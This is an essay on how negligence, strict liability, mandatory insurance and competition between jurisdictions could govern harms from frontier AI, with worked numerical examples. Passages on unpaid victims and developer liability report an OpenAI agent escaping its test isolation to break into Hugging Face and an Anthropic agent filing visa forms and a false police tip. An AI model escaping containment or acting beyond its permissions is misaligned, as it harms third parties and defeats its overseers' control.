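Most American injury suits rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known account of what counts as reasonable comes from Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sunk with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of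 an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The harbor was crowded and barges were constantly moving, so Hand thought it fair to require someone aboard during working hours. The barge's owner had to bear part of its own loss.

Suppose an AI developer can spend $3 million a year on isolating its agents from the internet during tests, and that this lowers the yearly chance of a $200 million harm to other companies from 4 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm falls by $6 million a year, from $8 million to $2 million. Because the precaution costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, a court applying Hand's test would find the developer negligent for leaving it out.

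Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. If every victim recovers, a developer without the precaution expects to pay $8 million a year in damages. With the precaution, it spends $3 million and expects to pay $2 million in damages, or $5 million in total, so it takes the precaution. No court has to decide whether it should have. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, counts this as an advantage, because judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to define reasonable care. The developer weighs the costs itself, and it knows its models better than a court does.

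### How much of a risky activity to do

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of drivers and pedestrians to show that the choice of rule also affects how much people drive. Even careful drivers have some accidents. Under negligence they pay nothing for these, so they ignore them when deciding how far to drive, and they drive too much. Under strict liability they pay, so they drive only when a trip is worth more to them than the harm they can expect it to cause. In a business, the effect works through prices. A taxi company that pays for every accident raises its fares to cover them, so passengers take fewer rides.

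For an AI developer, the activity might be running agents. Say the agents in the example earn $4 million a year before the cost of the precaution and any damages. Under negligence, the developer spends $3 million on the precaution, keeps $1 million and continues to run them. But the agents still impose $2 million of expected harm on other people, so they cost society $1 million a year more than they bring in. Under strict liability, the developer faces the whole $5 million and stops running them. Licensing would require an official to decide whether the agents were worth the risk, while strict liability leaves that decision to the developer, who has to pay for the harm.

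Shavell assumed that lawsuits cost nothing and, in the simplest version of his analysis, that victims could do nothing to protect themselves. He proved that when victims' behavior matters too, no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done gets everyone to behave efficiently. A hospital that expected developers to pay for every break-in might neglect its own security. A court could refuse to compensate careless hospitals, but a careful hospital would still have no reason to limit how many of its machines it connects to the internet. Strict liability can also discourage worthwhile activity if a developer pays for all the harm its model does but earns only part of the benefit, which is most likely with models that people use for free.

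### When only some victims collect

Now suppose only 40 percent of harms lead to payment. The precaution then reduces the developer's expected damages by $2.4 million (40% × $6 million), which is less than its cost, so the developer leaves it out. The developer also keeps running the agents, because it earns $4 million from them and expects to pay only $3.2 million (40% × $8 million) in damages.

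Multiplying damages by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4) corrects both decisions. A court that finds the developer liable then awards $500 million instead of $200 million. The developer pays for 40 percent of accidents, so each accident costs it $200 million on average, and the precaution is again worth $6 million to it.

| Rule (costs in $ million a year) | Cost without precaution | Cost with precaution | Takes the precaution? | Runs agents that earn 4? |
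|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, every victim recovers | 8 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability, every victim recovers | 8 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Negligence, 40% recover | 3.2 | 3 | Yes, barely | Yes |
| Strict liability, 40% recover | 3.2 | 3.8 | No | Yes |
| Strict liability, 40% recover, damages × 2.5 | 8 | 5 | Yes | No |

When victims go unpaid, negligence preserves a developer's incentive to take the precaution slightly better than strict liability does, because a developer that takes it owes nothing under negligence. The difference disappears if courts excuse accidents that the precaution would not have prevented, because the precaution would then save the developer only $2.4 million under either rule.

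Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award extra damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts, however, require morally reprehensible or intentional conduct before they award punitive damages, so a developer that was merely hard to catch would not qualify. Calandrillo (2012) considers this requirement unjustified on economic grounds. The Supreme Court has also tied the size of awards to the harm the plaintiff suffered, and in 2003 it indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A multiplier of 2.5 fits easily within that limit, but if only 5 percent of harms led to payment, the multiplier would have to be 20, which exceeds it.

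A legislature could write a multiplier into law, as Congress did when it tripled damages in antitrust cases. Somebody would still have to estimate what share of harms developers never pay for. If a developer actually paid for 80 percent of the harm it caused and the court multiplied damages by 2.5, it would pay twice the harm it caused.

### Why victims of AI may go unpaid

Some victims will never learn whom to sue. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize its agent was responsible for nearly a week. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An Anthropic agent tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* that Anthropic told the governments concerned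 only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in old logs. The White House responded by ordering frontier developers to disclose known incidents of this kind and help the organizations affected. Compulsory disclosure partly substitutes for a damages multiplier because it raises the share of victims who can claim.

A victim who knows which model was involved must still prove that it caused the loss. The developer holds most of the evidence, and several companies may have trained, adapted and deployed the system. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that these conditions systematically disadvantage claimants.

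A claim can also fail if a criminal used the model, because courts have often accepted that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation unless it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's carelessness. Ball thinks foreseeability is a poor limit here because intelligence underlies everything people do, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company whose lines the fraudster used. But AI developers already monitor use and refuse requests, which telephone companies mostly do not. Ball also notes that many of the industries protected from such suits are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and frontier AI is not.

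That argument does not help a developer whose own agent did the damage. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Even Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable when a model escapes from testing and defrauds people.

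Courts also tend to reject negligence claims for financial losses that do not follow from an injury or damage to the plaintiff's property. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient whose condition worsens may have a claim, but a supplier that loses a week of orders usually does not. The rule limits the number of lawsuits, but it excludes much of the damage that cyberattacks do.

Customers can sign away their claims. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Shavell's analysis suggests that this does little harm if customers understand the risk, because they will pay less for a riskier product. If they underestimate the risk, they will buy too much of the product. Strangers sign no such waiver, so the case for strict liability is strongest when they are the ones harmed.

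Ball argues that any liability rule would in practice be strict for developers that publish their models' weights, because keeping the weights private would always have allowed stronger safeguards. A developer that gives its model away also cannot raise the price to cover expected damages, so its main response would be to publish less. Publishing less may be right for a model that can be used to attack hospitals but wasteful for one that translates menus. Kahn lists a decline in open-source development among the drawbacks of strict liability. He adds that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses, which would make sense if they had to pay for their customers' mistakes anyway.

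Finally, the defendant may be out of reach. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. Patients can sue the local company, but the American company's liability is unsettled. An American court can rule against a foreign developer, but the victims will collect little if the developer has no assets in the United States. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points to agents with no owner.

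### Abnormally dangerous activities and defective products

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that courts generally require the activity to be uncommon, and highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Porcaro thinks advanced AI is a good candidate, since nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. He would let victims recover damages from both the company hosting a model and the person using it. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money.

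The requirement that the activity be uncommon could be a bigger obstacle, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A court could avoid this problem by defining the activity narrowly, for example as testing autonomous agents on hacking tasks with the safeguards turned down, which few companies do. Shavell would drop the requirement altogether, and his position is hard to fault on safety grounds, because an activity is no less dangerous when more people do it.

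Victims could also argue that a model is a defective product. American manufacturers are strictly liable for flaws in production, such as a cracked bottle. For flaws in design, most states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which in practice is close to Hand's test for negligence. Complaints about AI models mostly concern design, so strict product liability would often work much like negligence. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

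### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without fault for harm from defects. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. Each country must write the directive into its own law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

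The directive removes several of the obstacles above. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract, or reduce it because a third party's act also contributed to the harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can pursue the importer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

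But only individuals can claim under the directive, and ActuIA notes that it does not cover lost money. Patients injured when an attack disabled a hospital could sue if the model was defective, but the hospital could not. Hugging Face could not have used the directive either, because it is a company and because the break-in came from an internal test.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one wanted them to cover testing and development. A leading center-right member answered that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Harm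 during testing does look like a gap in liability law, since the product rules apply only once a product is on the market.

### Bills and lawsuits in the United States

Congress has not passed a general AI liability law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. It would also restrict liability waivers and make foreign developers name an American agent to receive lawsuits. Around the end of September 2026, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

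States have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court on October 14. Florida had sued in June. The eight states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values.

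These suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, not strict liability. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also argue that harm to teenagers and harm from rogue agents were both foreseeable. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for children and has found no other incident close to the one in July. A state can seek penalties on behalf of people who would never sue, so such cases can make a developer pay for some of the harm that goes uncompensated. But a developer that told the truth about a dangerous model would have a good defense against a claim of deception.

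It is still unclear how courts will treat autonomous agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that by late September OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and that Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

### Why libertarians disagree

Many libertarians see strict liability as part of property rights. Someone who damages another person's property should pay for it, however careful they were, much as a trespasser is liable even after an honest mistake about the boundary. The law professor Richard Epstein defended a version of this view in 1973. Strict liability appeals to critics of licensing because developers need nobody's permission and no official decides which risks are acceptable. In 1980 the economist Mario Rizzo added an argument based on what courts cannot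 know. As *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes it, courts cannot achieve efficiency in a changing world, so the law should not aim at it, and strict liability is better than negligence. On this reasoning, judges should not decide cases by comparing Hand's three quantities, because they cannot know them.

Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide whether the developer was careful, but it must decide whose conduct caused the loss, which is also hard. Suppose a criminal used a model to find a flaw in a company's software, then attacked a hospital that had not installed the update that fixed it. Property rights do not settle who caused the loss. A judge will probably ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which brings back the calculation that Rizzo wanted to avoid.

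Other libertarians and free-market writers fear the courts themselves. Ball observes that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set no precedent, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. Jurors with no expertise could set the first real standards for AI, in whichever case happened to reach them. Lawyers also pursue the richest defendant. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its part. By his estimate, only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, compared with 85 percent in the federal vaccine injury program. He worries that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its competition with China.

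Liability can still deter when verdicts are unpredictable, as long as awards match the harm on average. If juries awarded $100 million for half of the $200 million harms in the example and $300 million for the other half, the average would still be $200 million, and the precaution would still save a large developer $6 million. Consistently excessive awards would be a problem, and they could arise if plaintiffs sue the richest defendant. Landes and Posner found in the 1980s that punitive awards appeared to be rare outside cases of intentional wrongdoing, though they did not consider their data conclusive. Ball himself credits later reforms, including caps on damages and stricter standards for scientific evidence, with making the system more predictable. A small developer that one verdict could bankrupt still can't rely on the average, and would need an insurer to spread the risk.

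## Insurers as private safety regulators

An insurer that agrees to pay a developer's damages has a financial reason to prevent accidents. It can act before anyone is hurt, and it needs no state authority because the developer accepts its terms by buying the policy. That makes insurance attractive to critics of licensing. But a company that knows its insurer will pay may also become less careful. There are many examples of both effects in other industries.

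### From application to claim

Underwriting is deciding which risks to insure and at what price. The insurer asks an applicant about its products, safeguards and past incidents, and may send engineers to check the answers. It then sets a premium that should cover expected claims, overheads and a profit. It can refuse cover unless the applicant adopts certain controls, or offer a discount for adopting them, and it can inspect the company while the policy runs. The contract limits what the insurer will pay, excludes some losses and usually requires the company to pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible. After an accident the insurer investigates, and it may refuse to pay if the company broke the policy's terms.

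Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a $100 million claim. Overheads aside, an insurer would charge 2% × $100 million = $2 million a year. A control that cuts the chance to 1 percent halves the expected claims, so the insurer could take up to $1 million a year off the premium and be no worse off. With the full discount, a developer saves $400,000 a year by installing a control that costs $600,000. If the control costs $1.2 million a year, the developer reasonably does without it, because it costs more than the harm it would prevent.

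An uninsured developer with $100 million to lose would make the same decisions as an insured one if it judged the risk correctly. Insurance improves those decisions only when the developer could not cover the loss or underestimates the danger. In those cases, the insurer replaces a remote loss with an annual premium.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

The insurer can offer the discount only if it can tell whether the control is in use. If it can't, it charges $2 million either way, and the developer saves $600,000 by leaving the control out. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In this case insurance doubles the chance of an accident. A deductible helps, but it would have to reach $60 million before the developer's expected saving from the control (1% × $60 million) matched its cost, and the policy would then cover only $40 million of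 the claim. Sending an inspector is usually better.

Insurers also worry about adverse selection, in which the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy. If half of all developers have the control and the insurer cannot tell which, it has to charge everyone the average of $1.5 million. Developers with the control, who expect only $1 million in claims, may then drop out, and the insurer has to charge $2 million to those without it.

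Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites evidence that anxious people buy more insurance and overconfident people go without. If AI founders are as optimistic as other tech startup founders, the companies that most need an insurer's scrutiny may be the least likely to seek it. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but two research organizations, not the company, funded the paper.

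### The dispute over insurance as regulation

*Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, made an influential case for insurance as a form of regulation. It compared insurers to regulators, who set standards and monitor conduct, and to courts, which verify harm and decide who caused it. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money, and safer clients allow it to lower its prices and attract more business. Car insurers, for example, tested vehicles for crash safety long before the federal regulator did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

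In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz agree that insurers sometimes reduce harm but see strong reasons why they often will not. An insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen and it did not pay for the improvement. They also object to counting deductibles as regulation, since a deductible is the uninsured part of a loss.

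An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against discrimination suits focused more on coaching them to avoid being sued than on improving the workplace.

The studies that Trout collects suggest that insurers do better when they can observe their clients and when each loss is big enough to be worth preventing, though the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer still. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led companies to pollute more, but insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced them.

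### Boilers and computer networks

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers successfully regulating safety. Boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance as a single product. Its inspectors looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and an owner who ignored them could lose cover. The company spent much of its premium income on inspections because repairing a boiler cost less than rebuilding a factory.

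Insurers deserve only part of the credit for safer boilers. Massachusetts wrote compulsory boiler rules after an explosion at a Brockton shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and engineers published a national code a decade later. Many states then accepted insurers' inspections as proof that a boiler met the law. Public rules therefore backed the private inspectors, much as they backed Underwriters Laboratories.

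Cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s, has a weaker safety record. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed as regulation, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for shallow security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the criminals. Trout adds that insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches, which reduced clients' liability but kept others from learning what had gone wrong.

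Insurers dealt with the worst cyber losses mainly by excluding them from policies. Most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, the drug company Merck fought its insurers over roughly $1.4 billion in losses that the insurers said fell under an exclusion for acts of war. The two sides settled only in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

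CSIS also credits cyber underwriters with determining how companies handled security in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its acceptance of Schwarcz and Wolff's verdict. Both claims could be partly true if insurers spread a common checklist that did little to stop determined attackers. Boiler inspectors had an easier job because they did not face attackers who adapted to their checks. Cyber insurers also failed to pool their records of attacks, so each learned mostly from its own losses.

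AI changes at least as fast as computer security, but an insurer can test a model directly before deciding whether to cover it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) proposes using test scores in place of the loss records that insurers normally rely on. It estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles about every four months, so loss data would be out of date by the time an insurer had enough of it. Several of its authors work for insurers or brokers that would profit from a larger market for AI insurance.

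### What would have to be true for frontier AI

Trout's 2025 paper argues that an insurer cannot improve on companies that already take enough care, so Trout looks for reasons why frontier developers might take too little. Trout finds few where customers are the victims, because a model that makes things up loses sales, but finds more for rare disasters that harm strangers. Developers are racing for a market that some of their leaders believe will decide humanity's future, and work on remote dangers wins them no customers. Rivals can copy safety research, so each developer has reason to let others pay for it. A disaster would also damage the reputations of careful and careless developers alike.

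An insurer that covered all the leading developers would have a stake in solving these shared problems. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to insuring a whole neighborhood against fire.

Trout was surprised to find that developers' inability to pay was a lesser problem. The largest companies can buy at most about $20 billion of liability cover in total. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves, though Trout thought in 2025 that a bill of that size could bankrupt several startups. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash.

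That doubt also applies to premiums. A developer that would not change its behavior to protect $20 billion is unlikely to do so to save a few million dollars a year. If Trout is right about the race, an insurer would have to influence developers mainly through its inspections, research and power to refuse cover.

The paper then asks when insurers actually use such tools. Its main conditions compare with the state of frontier AI as follows.

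| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Companies would otherwise take too little care | Yes for disasters that harm strangers; much less for everyday harm to customers |
| Clients are few and large, so each is worth close attention | Yes |
| Policies are large and include the worst losses | No |
| Liability is clear, and strict enough that preventing harm costs less than fighting lawsuits | No |
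| Insurers can model the danger | Only for dangers they have already thought of |
| Technology changes slowly enough for insurers to know which precautions will work | No |
| A specialized insurer covers the risk, ideally one that its clients own | Not for catastrophes |
| One or a few insurers dominate, so they keep the benefit of their safety work | Not without government action |

The evidence on how well insurers model risk is mixed. They have covered nuclear accidents profitably for decades, but the September 11 attacks and the pandemic's business closures took them by surprise. Specialization also does not guarantee safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which employs engineers and adjusts premiums after inspecting plants, already covered nuclear operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

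Because the market does not meet several of these conditions by itself, Trout wants the law to require insurance, and thinks the success of this mandate would depend on its design. A broad mandate might require every AI company to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and the largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their own parent. A captive only moves money within the same company, so it adds no independent judgment.

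Trout prefers a narrow mandate that applies only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an outside insurer with a strong financial rating. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Probably no insurer would sell a policy above $500 million. The mandate would therefore need a new insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers, or failing that a pool of existing insurers.

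Either would probably be a monopoly. Trout sees this as an advantage, since no competitor could benefit from its safety research, but admits a danger under negligence law. Courts often judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so an insurer covering the whole industry might save money by keeping that standard low, an incentive that strict liability would remove.

### The market in 2026

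Insurers wrote many of today's business policies before generative AI became common, and those policies generally cover AI losses without mentioning them. The industry calls this silent coverage, and insurers have mostly not charged for it. According to Trout and Koyejo's report, nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. Only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

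Many insurers have now prepared to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and in July it confirmed it was drafting more for AI agents. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, according to CSIS, and by April state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the applicants. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

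Specialists offer explicit cover instead. Armilla insures companies for up to $25 million against failures such as a model making things up or breaking regulations. The AI Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million to clients that pass an audit against its AIUC-1 standard and submit to outside tests every quarter. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level.

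These firms are doing much of what Ben-Shahar and Logue described, but on a small scale. When Trout surveyed the market in 2025, products like theirs covered only small and medium-sized failures that harmed customers, the kind that competition already discourages. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones.

AI developers cannot buy enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million in cover by October 2025, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models.

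CSIS explains the retreat with a nine-part test that the actuary Baruch Berliner devised in 1982 to judge whether a risk is insurable. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three parts outright. Potential losses are very large, because one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Past losses are also a poor guide to future ones because they vary widely. False statements by a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's settlement came to $1.5 billion.

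CSIS most emphasizes that insurers cannot see how their clients use AI and so cannot price moral hazard or adverse selection. The insurer Mosaic has called AI too much of a "black box", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

CSIS sees insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing coverage, and mainly fears that businesses will stop adopting it. The effect on safety is harder to predict. A company is still liable for harms its policy excludes, so a large hospital that has to pay for its own AI mistakes may become more careful. But no insurer will inspect the hospital's AI, and a small clinic that could never pay a large judgment has little financial reason to change what it does.

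CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers so that insurers can trust what clients tell them. Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, funded the research. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance law scholar, think the alarm is overdone. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right that the market will grow, but cyber insurance became a large business without improving security much.

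### Insurers in place of verifiers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that insurers verify the safety of frontier AI developers. In an essay for AI Frontiers, he accepts that private experts may judge AI better than officials can, but objects that a verifier loses little when it is wrong. Under his plan, frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount and check that insurers could pay, and insurers would decide how dangerous each developer was. They could employ their own experts or hire an outside evaluator, who would then answer to the insurer that pays for mistakes. Carrying the insurance would not give developers immunity.

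Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, so routine updates to a model would not need a new contract. Starting a new frontier training run, publishing a model's weights or discovering unexpected abilities would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers normally charge more for risks they do not understand, which Weil likens to a tax on opacity. A developer could therefore lower its premium by giving evaluators better access.

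CSIS replies that verifiers, unlike the credit rating agencies before 2008, would need a public license, and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Neither rule addresses the fees, which gave the rating agencies a reason to be lenient. CSIS also notes that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at risk. That is true, but it supports Weil's case for involving an insurer.

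Weil does not claim that premiums would reflect the most extreme dangers. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a disaster has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. He adds that many precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme harms. For example, the failures behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could also contribute to a far worse incident. The overlap is probably large for containment and security. It is smaller for biological weapons, because an insurer would learn little from years of ordinary claims about whether a model could help someone make one.

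### Whether insurers would relax their terms too

Insurers compete for clients, as verifiers do. But unlike a verifier, an insurer loses money on a bad client even if nobody discovers that the insurer was careless. An insurer can also keep a risky client by charging it more, whereas a verifier that finds serious faults must either fail the client or overlook them.

Competition can still favor whichever insurer is most optimistic. Suppose five insurers honestly estimate a developer's expected claims at $1.2 million, $1.6 million, $2 million, $2.4 million and $2.8 million a year, and the true figure is the average, $2 million. If each charges its own estimate, the developer buys from the cheapest, and that insurer loses $800,000 a year on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced insurers guard against it by adding a margin when a risk is uncertain, but an insurer eager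 to enter a new market may deliberately underprice to gain customers and data.

Underpricing can take years to show. If the yearly chance of a claim is 2 percent, there is about a 90 percent chance that five years will pass without one, and the premiums will look like pure profit. Some researchers suspect that underwriters sell cheap policies against slow-developing risks and leave the losses to their successors. Outside checks on insurers are stronger than those on AI verifiers. European rules, for instance, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence. Such rules don't prevent underpricing, but they make it more likely that an insurer can pay the resulting claims.

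The policy limit also restricts how much care an insurer will demand. Suppose a control would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. It would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year but save an insurer with a $50 million limit only $50,000. An insurer considering only its own claims would not insist on the control if it cost $1 million a year, even though the public would gain ten times that.

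Compulsory insurance would give insurers much more leverage, because a developer that could not get it would have to stop. Weil accepts this, and sees it as a sign that the system is working when a developer slows down because it cannot afford its premium. With several insurers, though, a developer would need only one to cover it, so the most lenient insurer could set the standard for the industry. Trout's single insurer would prevent that, but its refusal would stop a developer as completely as a licensor's would.

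## Competition among states and countries

Developers can look for a lenient government as well as a lenient insurer. Some economists think such competition is healthy, because a government that can lose residents and businesses has a reason to serve them well. The best-known version of this idea comes from Charles Tiebout, who later wrote about polycentric cities with Vincent Ostrom. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) asked how a government could learn which public services people want, since voters who say they want a service may have to pay for it. He argued that people reveal their preferences by moving. A family that cares about schools chooses a suburb with good ones and pays the taxes. If higher wages for lifeguards raise taxes in beach towns, residents who never swim may leave.

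Tiebout's model assumes that residents can move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and do not need to live near a job. It also assumes that each community has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and that no community's services help or harm its neighbors. Tiebout knew that this last assumption often fails, for instance when poor policing in one town leads to crime in the next. He thought that large spillovers of this kind might justify some form of integration, and that his argument was weaker for states than for towns. Stiglitz (1982) found in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* that competition among communities is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions.

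Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab extended the reasoning to firms in 1988. In their basic model, communities that compete for investment still set sensible pollution limits, because residents weigh higher wages against dirtier air. This result holds only if the pollution stays inside the community that permits it.

### Two states and one accident

Suppose two states each have a safety rule for AI developers. A state that relaxes its rule gains $6 million a year in jobs and taxes, but the weaker rule causes $10 million a year in expected accident damage. The table gives each state's gain or loss in millions of dollars, with state A first.

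| Which states relax the rule | Accidents stay in the state that relaxed it | Both states share every accident equally |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | −4, 0 | +1, −5 |
| Only B | 0, −4 | −5, +1 |
| Both | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |

When the harm from a state's accidents falls entirely within that state, relaxing its rule loses it $4 million whatever the other state does, so both keep their rules. When the states share the harm, A gains by relaxing even if B does not, because it collects $6 million and bears only $5 million of the harm. If B has already relaxed, A still does better by relaxing too, because it loses $4 million instead of $5 million. Both states therefore relax, and each ends up $4 million worse off than if both had kept their rules.

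More competitors make this worse. With 50 equal states, a state that relaxes its rules bears only $200,000 of the $10 million in expected harm. It would gain from relaxing them unless the expected harm exceeded $300 million. A national government can prevent the race by setting a minimum standard for all its states, but no authority can set one for all countries.

### The Delaware dispute

American lawyers have debated competition among states for decades, mostly in corporate law. A company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and the law of the state it chooses governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware has attracted far more large companies than its size would suggest. In a 1933 dissent that Verstein quotes, Justice Louis Brandeis described the states' competition for charters as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

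In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, revived the charge that states competed for incorporation fees by weakening shareholders' rights, because managers chose where to incorporate. Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, which would give managers a reason to choose good ones. Roberta Romano became the best-known defender of this view, often called the race to the top.

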